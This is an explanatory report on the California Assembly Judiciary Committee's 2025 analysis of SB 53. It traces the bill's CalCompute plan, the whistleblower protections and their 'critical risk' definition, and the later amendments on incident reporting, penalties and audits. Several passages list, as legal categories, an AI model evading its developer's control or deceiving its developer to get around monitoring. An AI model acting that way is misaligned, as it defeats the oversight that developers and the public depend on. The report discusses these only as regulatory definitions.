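# The California Assembly Judiciary Committee's Analysis of SB 53 (2025)

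## What is this analysis, and which version of SB 53 did it examine?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, California's law on the most advanced artificial intelligence, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Before a California bill reaches the governor, committees in both houses of the Legislature hear it, and their staff write an analysis for each hearing. The Assembly Judiciary Committee, chaired by Assemblymember Ash Kalra, heard SB 53 on 1 July 2025. Tom Clark, one of the committee's lawyers, wrote the analysis for that hearing (the Judiciary analysis). It covers the 23 May 2025 version of the bill.

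Clark opened with two "key issues". The first was whether California should set up a consortium to make recommendations for "CalCompute", a public cloud computing cluster. The second was whether the state should forbid AI developers to stop employees and contractors from disclosing activities that pose a "critical risk". The bill defined a critical risk as a danger of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by one of four listed means. All 12 committee members voted for the bill.

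On 1 July, SB 53 contained none of the rules it is now mainly known for, so the Judiciary analysis does not review them. Those rules, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), make large AI developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and pay penalties for violations.

### What a committee analysis is

A committee analysis is the staff report that legislators receive before they hear a bill. It summarises the bill and the existing law, comments on both, and lists the organisations that have registered a position. The legislator who wrote the bill supplies a statement, and supporters and opponents send letters that the analyst can quote, but the comments are the analyst's own. In his comments on SB 53, Clark wrote that the bill's definition of critical risk was so narrow that it might not protect any disclosures, though he did not recommend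 how to vote.

The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *2025 Bill Summary* (2025) counts 306 bills assigned to the committee that year and names five lawyers, who would each have about 60 bills if the work were split evenly. SB 53 was third of 26 items on the committee's *Agenda* (2025) for 1 July, between a bill on rent-setting algorithms and one on arbitration clauses.

SB 53 went to two Assembly committees because it touched two fields. Judiciary deals with contracts, liability and employment rights, including whistleblower protection, and the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (the Privacy Committee) deals with technology. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a legislative tracking page, the Assembly referred the bill on 5 June to Privacy first and Judiciary second, then reversed the order a week later. If the original order had stood, Clark might well have had the transparency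 rules in front of him when he wrote the analysis.

California judges may also use committee analyses, as part of a statute's legislative history, to work out its purpose when the wording is ambiguous. In *Kaufman & Broad Communities v. Performance Plastering* (2005), the state's Court of Appeal listed the legislative documents that judges may use this way and those they may not. It allowed committee reports and analyses, but not letters and statements by a bill's author that never reached the Legislature as a whole.

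But an analysis isn't binding, and Clark's would probably carry less weight than most in a dispute over the final law, because the Legislature rewrote the definition he focused on most. A court could still use it to see what problem legislators knew about before they changed the text.

### From SB 1047 to the text of May 2025

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. He introduced the first, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. It would have required developers of powerful AI models to adopt safeguards against "critical harms" and created a state body to oversee them. The Legislature passed it in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the public cluster, gives these dates in its history of the two bills.

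The vetoed bill also contained whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute, neither of which had drawn much criticism. A commentary in CalMatters (2025) described CalCompute as "hidden in the bill" while coverage centred on the safety rules. In the transcript on CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2025), Wiener tells the Judiciary Committee that the two pieces were "not at the center of the controversy" and that he built SB 53 from them.

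After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, two weeks before the hearing. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, told the committee that the report found unclear but growing evidence of some severe risks from advanced AI and recommended, among other things, protecting whistleblowers. When he introduced SB 53, Wiener had said he might add some of the group's ideas once he had seen them. Clark mentioned neither SB 1047 nor the working group, so a legislator who read only his analysis would not have learned that SB 53 was what remained of a larger bill, or what might be added back to it.

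The table follows the bill from introduction to signature, with dates and votes from LegiScan.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces SB 53 | – |
| 27 February | Wiener amends the bill | – |
| 25 March | Senate Governmental Organization Committee; new version on 27 March | 13–0 |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee; new version the same day, **the one Clark analysed** | 6–0 |
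| 28 May | Senate floor | 37–0 |
| 1 July | **Assembly Judiciary Committee** | 12–0 |
| 8 July | Wiener amends the bill; incident reporting and civil penalties enter | – |
| 16 July | Privacy Committee; new version on 17 July | 9–0 |
| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee; new version on 2 September | 11–1 |
| 5 September | Amendments on the Assembly floor | – |
| 11 September | Privacy Committee, second hearing | 12–1 |
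| 12 September | Assembly floor | 59–7 |
| 13 September | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs; the bill becomes Chapter 138 of 2025 | – |

LegiScan records the 16 July vote as 9–0 in its history of the bill but 10–0 in its list of roll calls. Nobody voted against SB 53 in any committee or on any floor until 29 August. The 12–0 vote on 1 July is therefore weak evidence of how legislators felt about regulating AI companies, since the bill did not yet regulate them much.

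### What the bill contained on 1 July

The May version would have barred a developer from using any rule or contract to stop employees from reporting a critical risk, or from reporting that the developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed such risks. It would also have barred the developer from retaliating against employees who made these reports. Employees could have reported to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Outside firms that provided certain services to the developer would have had a similar right to report.

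Clark's summary is fairly thin on how any of this would work. For that it is better to read the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the March version, from which a good deal is missing in Clark's:

- "Developer" meant only a company that had trained a foundation model (an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) with computing power costing at least $100 million.
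- Each developer had to run an anonymous internal channel for reports and send the person who had made one a monthly update.
- An employee who suffered retaliation could sue. Once the employee had shown that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway.

The first item matters most for judging which companies the bill covers. Very few companies spend $100 million on training a single model, but a reader of Clark's summary could think that SB 53 covered AI developers in general.

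This version did not require developers to publish a safety protocol or tell the state about dangerous incidents, and it gave the Attorney General no civil penalties to seek. It relied on lawsuits by employees for enforcement. Clark told members that Wiener intended to take further amendments in the Privacy Committee, mostly on matters within that committee's jurisdiction, and that "they are not addressed in this analysis". Wiener made the first of those amendments on 8 July, and John Bennett, of the Privacy Committee's staff, analysed the larger bill.

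The Judiciary Committee's year-end summary, dated November 2025, still indexes SB 53 as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". By then the law had passed, and its official title was "Artificial intelligence models: large developers".

### CalCompute

CalCompute is meant to be a staffed cluster of computers that researchers and startups could use without renting capacity from a large technology company. The argument for it is that the private market has spread computing power unevenly. The Senate committee's staff quoted a *Washington Post* report that Meta aimed to buy 350,000 of the specialised chips that AI models run on, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68.

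Clark described the arrangements approvingly. A consortium of fourteen members within the state's Government Operations Agency would draw up a framework for the cluster and try to place the cluster within the University of California. The agency's secretary would choose eight members, and the leaders of the Senate and the Assembly would choose three each, from universities, labour organisations, other interested groups and technical experts. The agency would send the framework to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and the consortium would then dissolve.

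Clark based the policy argument almost entirely on a December 2024 report by the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state body that studies how California's government works. The first of the report's nine recommendations was that California develop its own cloud-based AI computing centre, which state agencies, universities, non-profits and startups could use at an affordable price. The commission thought the state might earn money by selling access to other governments and private companies. Clark added, in what seems to be partly his own argument, that companies like Meta and Google do extraordinary research but answer to shareholders, and that a public system could be run more closely in the public interest.

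He then wrote that SB 53 "does precisely what the Little Hoover Commission report called for". This goes too far, because the commission wanted California to invest in a computing centre and own it, while SB 53 ordered a plan for one. The Senate floor analysis from May was more careful, noting that the bill "does not establish CalCompute". It also reported the agency's estimate that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million to $7.5 million.

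Clark also left out that the CalCompute section takes effect only when the Legislature funds it. He expected the Legislature to appropriate money to build the cluster once the framework was finished, but until the section is funded, there is no consortium to write the framework. The Senate committee's staff had explained this in April.

The condition has delayed the project. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition reported that the Legislature had not appropriated any money, and the coalition was nominating candidates for a consortium that the state could not yet form. The Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) for 28 April lists an SB 53 item under the Department of Technology but no CalCompute item under the Government Operations Agency. In August 2026 the state's register of agency reports, California Agency Reports, still listed the framework as due on 1 January 2027, with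 nothing filed.

A private non-profit has taken the name CalCompute and plans to write its own framework report by the same deadline, but this would not be the report the law requires. In July 2026 it was asking donors for about $14,000 to cover AI tools and rented computing power, a small fraction of the state's estimate for the official plan.

The demand Clark described continues. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers*, a CalMatters story of 28 November 2026, reports that the state's community colleges are asking for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network. The University of California, the law's preferred home for CalCompute, is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal.

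### The hearing

Wiener began by thanking his sponsors for helping defeat a proposal in Congress to block state regulation of AI, which had just failed 99 to 1. He then presented the bill as it stood and said he was working with the Privacy Committee on what to take from the working group's report. Members therefore knew from both Wiener and Clark that they were voting on an unfinished bill.

Each side could call two main witnesses, who had about two minutes each. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor, spoke about CalCompute. She said that Stanford had 300 of the specialised chips that AI needs, while Microsoft had 1.8 million, and cited New York's Empire AI consortium, with more than 200 researchers, as proof that a state could address the gap. Calvin argued for the whistleblower protections. He said that employees at the major AI companies would probably be the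 first to notice a new danger, but existing law protected them only if they reported a violation of the law, and few laws covered AI. He also stressed that the bill was narrow, applying only to very large companies, extremely severe harms, and reports made to a short list of recipients.

Three more supporters gave their names, among them a representative of the University of California. When Kalra asked for opponents, nobody came forward.

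The vice-chair, Diane Dixon, liked the bill but read part of the funding condition aloud and asked whether the bill would expire on 1 January 2027. Wiener answered only the question about expiry, saying that the consortium would dissolve but the whistleblower protections would continue and "CalCompute will still exist". The last claim was an overstatement, because nothing in the bill would create CalCompute. Nobody then asked who would pay for it. A few minutes later, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Privacy Committee, brought up the cost and said she hoped public-private partnerships might meet it.

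Bauer-Kahan was also the member who used Clark's work most. She supported the bill because it would let employees speak before a disaster, while existing law made them wait for a violation. She said that if a company's own tests pointed to a risk of a biological weapon, the world should know in time to prepare. But she had read the committee analysis and shared its doubt about the 100-casualty threshold. She remarked that she and Wiener were both Jewish and believed every life to be sacred, so "do you have to kill a hundred people?" Wiener did not address the question. Kalra agreed that the whistleblower provisions could use "some fine tuning" and left it to Bauer-Kahan's committee, where the bill went next.

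## Why did the analysis doubt that the bill would protect whistleblowers, and did the law answer it?

Clark accepted that employees of AI companies needed more protection than California law gave them. He doubted that SB 53 would provide it, because the bill protected reports of a "critical risk" and defined that term very narrowly. The final law kept much of the definition. It addressed his concern better by giving AI developers new legal duties and letting employees report breaches of them, which he had not suggested.

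### The gap in existing law

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law for private employees, bars employers from adopting rules that stop employees from giving certain information to a government agency, to someone with authority over them, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It also bars retaliation against employees who do so. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, an online legal library, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information "discloses a violation" of a statute, rule or regulation. The belief can be mistaken if it is reasonable, but it must be about lawbreaking.

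Calvin said at the hearing that few laws covered AI. The sponsors made the same point in a letter that Clark quoted in his analysis, which is among the documents on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). They contrasted AI with established industries, where a serious hazard usually breaks some safety regulation. They added that companies use broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, which often forbid nearly every disclosure that the law does not explicitly protect.

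Clark called this argument persuasive and pointed out that state employees already have wider protection, which covers reports of waste and other government misconduct whether or not it is illegal. The governor's working group saw the same gap and noted, as an example, that a company may create a clear risk without breaking any law if it releases a model without following its own safety policy.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups disagreed, arguing that existing law was enough. Their letter, which Bennett quoted in his analysis for the September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), cited a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither law fills the gap well, because a model that could help somebody make a weapon endangers the public more than the developer's own staff,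 and Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers corporate fraud. The groups' better argument was that tying protection to illegal acts sets a clear standard, while researchers can disagree about what counts as a risk.

Clark seems to have been mistaken when he wrote that existing law protects "all employees and most contractors". The state's workplace notice, *Whistleblower Protection Act*, names employees as the protected class. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an assessment of the final law by the legal think tank LawAI, says that section 1102.5 does not extend to contractors. The May bill therefore offered contractors more than Clark's analysis suggested.

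### What the May bill would have added

Under the May bill, employees no longer needed a violation of the law to report a critical risk or false statements about how the developer managed one.

It also treated contractors as employees. An early version on CalMatters covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess or manage the risk, and the July version also named freelancers, agency workers and board members.

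Contractors could report to the same people as other employees. Outside firms that helped the developer assess or manage critical risk could report only to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or the developer itself, and nobody gained protection for going to the press.

### Clark's case against "critical risk"

A critical risk had to be "foreseeable and material". Besides passing the threshold of 100 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the harm had to come about through one of four means:

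- the creation and release of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack;
- conduct by the model, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
- the model evading the control of its developer or user.

Clark could see no reason for setting the threshold at 100 "as opposed to 50 or even one". Wiener's office and the sponsors had told the committee that they mainly wanted to protect disclosures about potential catastrophes, which explains why the threshold was high but not why it was 100.

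The analysis gave two examples of how the bill's casualty threshold and its list of dangers could together leave employees unprotected. An employee who reported a model that caused 500 deaths by a means not on the list would have no protection. An employee who reported a danger that was on the list, such as the release of a biological weapon, would also have no protection if fewer than 100 people might die.

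The case of the 500 deaths is less likely than it sounds because the list is broad. The item on criminal conduct alone covers most of the serious crimes that a model might commit by itself. But the list leaves out ordinary accidents, such as wrong doses recommended by a model that many hospitals rely on. It also leaves out a person using a model to plan an attack with conventional explosives.

Clark next objected that no employee could predict how many people would die. The bill's wording partly answers this, since the employee needed only reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed such a risk, and did not have to produce a figure. An employee could easily conclude that a pathogen capable of starting a pandemic would meet the "more than 100" threshold, but would find it much harder to judge a cyberattack on a hospital network or a model that has begun to evade its monitoring.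 An employee facing one of the harder cases would want to know before speaking whether the law applied, and the employer's lawyers could dispute the estimate afterwards.

### Would harm on this scale already be illegal?

If Clark's last argument was correct, much of the whistleblower section was pointless. He suggested that any AI development that killed more than 100 people with a biological weapon, or caused a $1 billion loss through a cyberattack, "would necessarily entail the violation of some law". Section 1102.5 would then already protect anyone who reported it, and he could not see what the bill added.

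This treats the harm as if it had already happened. The bill protected reports of a risk, which are most useful before anyone is hurt. Suppose an engineer finds that an unreleased model gives a novice workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, and the company decides to release it anyway. Nobody has made a weapon yet, and in July 2025 the release itself might well have been legal.

The engineer knows about a danger but has no clear violation to disclose. To rely on section 1102.5, the engineer would have to argue that the release broke an existing law, risking their career if a court disagreed. Under the May bill, the engineer would have needed only reasonable cause to believe that the risk was real and large enough.

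Clark had accepted this point a few paragraphs earlier, when he agreed with the sponsors that dangerous AI work may break no law. The two positions are hard to reconcile. His argument also leaves out the protection for contractors and for reports of false statements. So he went too far in writing that the bill might not protect "any employee disclosures", but he was right that the combination of number and list was arbitrary.

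### The two possible amendments

Clark offered Wiener two ways to rewrite the definition in the next committee, depending on what the bill was meant to do. He added that the wording could stay as it was if Wiener wanted to protect only reports of more than 100 casualties caused by the listed means.

One amendment, for a bill meant to cover threats to any human life, changed "more than 100 people" to "one or more people" and deleted the four means, but kept $1 billion in damage as an alternative. This is the one-person amendment in the table below.

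The other amendment was for a bill about catastrophic events whose death toll nobody can predict. It kept the four means, deleted the casualty figure and the $1 billion figure, and changed "will result in" to "could result in". This is the "list-only amendment" in the table.

The table shows whether each danger would count as a critical risk or, in the final law, a catastrophic risk. The top two rows are Clark's cases. An employee whose information also discloses a violation of law can rely on section 1102.5 for any danger in the table.

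| Danger | May bill | One-person amendment | List-only amendment | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 deaths by a means not on the list | No | Yes | No | No |
| Release of a biological weapon that would kill or seriously injure fewer than 100 people | No | Yes | Yes | Only if more than 50 people |
| A minor cyberattack that injures nobody | No | No | Yes | No |
| A cyberattack that a person directs, with $2 billion in damage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

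Only the one-person amendment would have covered both of Clark's cases. It would also have covered much else, including any foreseeable risk that a model might seriously injure a single user, so SB 53 would no longer have been a law about catastrophes. That breadth is not necessarily a fault, since New York's whistleblower law, as LawAI notes, covers significant harm to even one person.

The list-only amendment is too broad in a different way. Clark thought the listed acts were grave enough without any death toll, which is true of a nuclear weapon but hardly of every cyberattack. The amendment would also have covered petty theft by a model acting alone. Clark could have suggested dropping the threshold for weapons and keeping one for the other three means.

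### What the Legislature changed

Wiener adopted neither amendment. On 8 July he replaced "critical risk" with "catastrophic risk" and kept the threshold at more than 100 people. In the July analysis on CalMatters, Bennett said the "high threshold" would capture "only the most dire situations". He said little about the whistleblower provisions because they belonged to the Judiciary Committee, which had "thoroughly analyzed" them, although Kalra had left their fine-tuning to Bennett's committee two weeks earlier.

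There was a practical reason to keep the threshold high, because from July the definition of catastrophic risk also determined what developers had to publish and report. A one-person threshold would have expanded those duties too. But the Legislature could have set a lower threshold for whistleblowers alone, since the final law defines the term separately for the TFAIA and for the whistleblower chapter, whose text appears in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. Both definitions set the threshold at more than 50 people, a figure Clark had mentioned in passing.

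The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as signed by Newsom, also changed other parts of the definition. A developer's activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm, where the May bill spoke of a risk that they "will result in" it, and this makes a risk easier to report. But the harm must now arise from "a single incident". LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times, which might not qualify.

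The list of means also became narrower. The May bill counted any cyberattack, but the final law counts one only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same condition applies to the listed crimes, which are now limited to murder, assault, extortion and theft. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the danger does not count as a catastrophic risk, even if it threatens many people. In this respect, the Legislature adopted a narrower definition than the one Clark had called too restrictive.

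The final law, as published on FindLaw, also added a requirement that the employee have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. This makes the prediction problem that worried Clark somewhat worse. The trade groups also disliked the phrase because they thought it was subjective and would leave companies unsure which reports the law covered.

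The law's best answer to Clark is its protection for the other kind of report. The May bill protected employees who reported false statements about critical risk. The final law protects those who report any violation of the TFAIA, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk (unless made reasonably and in good faith) and requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

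It can therefore now be a violation for a company to ignore its own safety policy when it releases a model, as in the working group's example. Any employee of a large developer who reasonably believes that this has happened can report it under section 1102.5, without having to estimate deaths or check a list of means. LawAI considers the larger number of reportable safety issues the law's major success.

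### How contractors lost protection

Until September, the bill protected anyone who performed services for a developer, including contractors who worked on catastrophic risk. The amendments of 5 September replaced "employee" with "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excluded contractors and outside firms. Bennett told members that auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection under these provisions. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, he listed the removal of contractors among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

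The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had raised those concerns in July. They feared that calling contractors "employees" in one law would create a risk of misclassification later, presumably because someone could cite that law in disputes over who counts as an employee for other purposes. They also feared that people would abuse the protections, harming developers' trade secrets and reputations, and thought too many workers might qualify.

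But the same letter suggested a way to keep contractors in the bill, which was to define a "covered person" who could be either an employee or a contractor. This would have addressed the worry about misclassification. The Legislature instead chose a term that left contractors out, which gave industry more than it had asked for.

The main argument against the removal is that it leaves out people who are well placed to see a danger. LawAI says that AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. It suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but that is uncertain.

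The new definition also narrowed protection for ordinary employees, which in earlier versions had not depended on their jobs. Engineers who help to train a model but have no safety responsibilities may now be unprotected if they report a danger that breaks no law. It is unclear exactly which employees the definition covers. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to loss of property, so a broad reading of "covered employee" could include information security staff. A narrow reading might include only part of the safety team. LawAI expects the term to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but says a court may have to decide.

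### Assessments of the final protections

Anthropic, a developer that SB 53 was written to govern, supported the bill and listed "clear whistleblower protections" among its benefits. LawAI judged the protections a partial success. It welcomed the "reasonable cause" standard, which is generally friendly to whistleblowers, and the rule that once an employee shows a link between their report and how they were treated, the developer must justify that treatment. It also praised the anonymous internal reporting channel, because the developer must update the employee every month and tell its officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

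Only large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have to run such a channel. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only one such developer, OpenAI, though others have probably qualified since then because of newer models.

An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the reporting channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded worry may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if their identity leaks and the company retaliates. The law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who made a report.

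LawAI also thinks the penalty for retaliation is too small. The state can fine a developer up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the TFAIA's other rules. The employee can also sue for damages and a court order, which is probably the larger deterrent. Even a protected report may achieve little, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law.

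LawAI's criticism that the channels outside the company have no confidentiality requirements seems too strong. Existing law requires the Attorney General to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during the initial review, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

There are no official figures yet on how many employees have used the protections. Each year from 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed.

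## How did incident reporting and civil penalties enter the bill after the analysis?

Wiener added incident reporting and civil penalties on 8 July 2025, a week after the Judiciary Committee voted. His amendments put the TFAIA into a bill that had dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. He announced the change the next day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which said the new provisions drew on the recommendations of the governor's working group.

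The 8 July text left the penalty amounts blank. The Privacy Committee heard the bill on 16 July. Bennett's 53-page analysis for that hearing covered the new text and a long list of further amendments that Wiener had agreed to. Those amendments entered the bill the next day and included the penalty amounts. In early September the Legislature cut back much of what Wiener had added in July, and that narrower version became law.

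### Which companies had to comply

The 8 July text covered any company that had trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This figure counts all the arithmetic used in training and is ten times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. The working group had warned that computing power alone is an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate. According to Bennett's July analysis, Wiener therefore agreed to add a second test, annual revenue above $100 million, which would also spare small startups.

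In September the Legislature raised the revenue test to $500 million and divided developers into two groups. A company above the computing threshold is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also pass the revenue test. All frontier developers must report incidents, but most of the publishing duties apply only to large ones.

The July versions would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to giving that power to an office without technical expertise. Under the final law, the Department of Technology makes recommendations about the definition each year, and the Legislature decides whether to change it.

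Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. The state does not tell them what the framework should require. Bauer-Kahan said at the July hearing that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and will then have to follow them (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

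The July text also made developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used internally. Under the final law, large developers send summaries of these assessments to the state in confidence, normally every three months.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The July text listed four kinds of critical safety incident, and the 17 July amendments added a fifth. The California Legislature's text of the final law lists four again, three of them with stricter conditions.

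| Event | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them | Always counts | Counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Counts | Counts |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death, injury, or financial or property damage | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury |
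| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always counts | Counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| A model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Counts from 17 July | Does not count |

The change to the first row probably weakens safety the most. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and any injury may come months later. The July text would have required the developer to report the theft to the state within 15 days. Under the final law, the developer does not have to report it until somebody is hurt, when it may be too late to do much about it.

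The fifth kind would also have warned the state early, for example when a model became able to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Some of this information still becomes public, because a large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. But a model might reach a threshold long before its release, or the company might never release it.

Bennett's September analysis lists the narrower incident categories among the changes made in response to opponents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

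### Deadlines and the industry's objections

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The final law also requires the developer to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

Bennett thought 15 days might be too slow in an emergency. He noted that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, allowed only 72 hours, and he questioned whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an immediate threat. The 17 July amendments therefore required developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Developers must still report the incident to the state within 15 days.

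The final law kept both deadlines but changed who receives the 15-day report. Under the July version of the bill, the report went to the Attorney General. Under the September version, it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency.

The September changes may have left a gap in the 24-hour rule. Bennett's example of an emergency was a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. But the rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and if nobody has been hurt yet, this discovery may not fit any of the four remaining categories. The law may therefore not require the developer to call the police, though a responsible one would anyway. Under the 17 July text, the discovery could have counted as the model reaching a danger threshold. Bennett used the same example in September, so the gap was probably unintended.

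The Chamber of Commerce and its allies accepted that 15 days might be reasonable but objected that a company might not know all the facts by then. The final law answers most of this objection, because the first report needs little detail and the developer can file an amended one when it learns more. The groups still repeated the objection in September. The amendment leaves open the harder question of when a company has "discovered" an incident that it is still investigating.

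Their other objection concerned downstream developers, meaning companies that adapt another developer's model or build products on it. The trade groups said the original developer could not report incidents in systems it did not control, especially if it had released the model openly for anyone to modify. They wanted the bill to specify that a developer's duties end once an unaffiliated company has substantially changed the model.

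The Legislature did not add that exemption. A developer must still report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, which could include a modified copy. The final law does exclude harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The duty to report also begins only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never hears about an accident at a customer's business has not broken the rule. The objection therefore seems overstated about liability, though the law sets no standard for how hard a developer must look for incidents.

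### From blank amounts to a $1 million cap

The 8 July text provided for one maximum penalty for ordinary violations and another for wilful or reckless ones, but left both amounts blank. The 17 July amendments replaced these with three tiers, based on whether the company knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious physical injury or catastrophe.

| Violation | 17 July version | Final law |
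|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, without such a risk | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first violation | Up to $1 million |
| Knowing without such a risk, or unknowing with one | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million |
| Knowing, with such a risk | Up to $1 million, then up to $10 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million |

Suppose a large developer discovers a critical safety incident on 1 March and must report it by 16 March. A clerical mistake makes the report ten days late, but the delay puts nobody in danger.

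Under the July tiers, the company would have paid no penalty for a first mistake of this kind. The amendments treated a missed deadline as fixed once the developer submitted the document. If the company had delayed on purpose, the maximum penalty would have been $100,000. If it had also known that the delay put lives at risk, the maximum would have been $1 million, or $10 million if it had done the same before.

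Under the final law, the maximum is $1 million in all of these cases. The amount must depend on the severity of the violation, so the clerical mistake should draw a small penalty or none. But the Attorney General could sue without first giving the company a chance to fix the mistake.

Bennett described the final penalties as much more lenient than those in SB 1047, which is true for the worst conduct. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model that caused serious harm, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million to train, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. Under SB 53, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which is unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain much more by hiding an incident.

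For minor violations, though, the final law is potentially harsher than the July version. The trade groups had asked for 60 days to fix any violation. The July version allowed 30 days for the least serious ones, but the Legislature removed that allowance in September, when the groups complained that the bill threatened a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". The Legislature could have met the industry's complaint by lowering the top penalty and keeping the tiers, without weakening the law against deliberate violations.

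The penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A company that passes the computing threshold but earns $400 million a year must report critical safety incidents, but the TFAIA sets no penalty for failing to report them.

### Who can go to court

Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under the TFAIA. A person injured by a model cannot sue under the Act, and neither can an employee who knows that their company has ignored its own safety framework.

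An employee's own lawsuit is for retaliation, under the whistleblower chapter of the Labor Code. Suppose a company fires a safety engineer for telling the Attorney General that it had failed to report an incident. The Attorney General could sue over the missing report, and the engineer could sue over the firing. The engineer could win even if the company had no duty to report the incident, as long as the engineer had reasonable cause to believe it did.

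The employee's suit is also broader in that it can be brought against frontier developers of any size. The court can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. It can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order.

### The audit clause

The 17 July amendments would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. A summary would have gone to the Attorney General within 30 days.

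Bennett argued strongly for the audit requirement. He compared a company that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam, and noted that the working group had recommended outside evaluation. The main argument against it was that few qualified AI auditors existed and the field had no agreed standards. The 2030 start date was meant to give the market time to grow.

The Legislature removed the clause requiring outside audits in September. A large developer must now describe its approach to using outside evaluators and report how much they were involved in assessing each new model, but it doesn't have to use any. This makes the law harder to enforce. The Attorney General can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but without an auditor's summary the office would have to learn of the breach from an employee, a journalist or the company itself.

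### What enforcement would cost

In August, staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated the cost of the 17 July version. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first financial year and $2 million each year after that, mostly on eight new posts for lawyers, analysts and other staff. It said it would need extra funding to carry out the bill.

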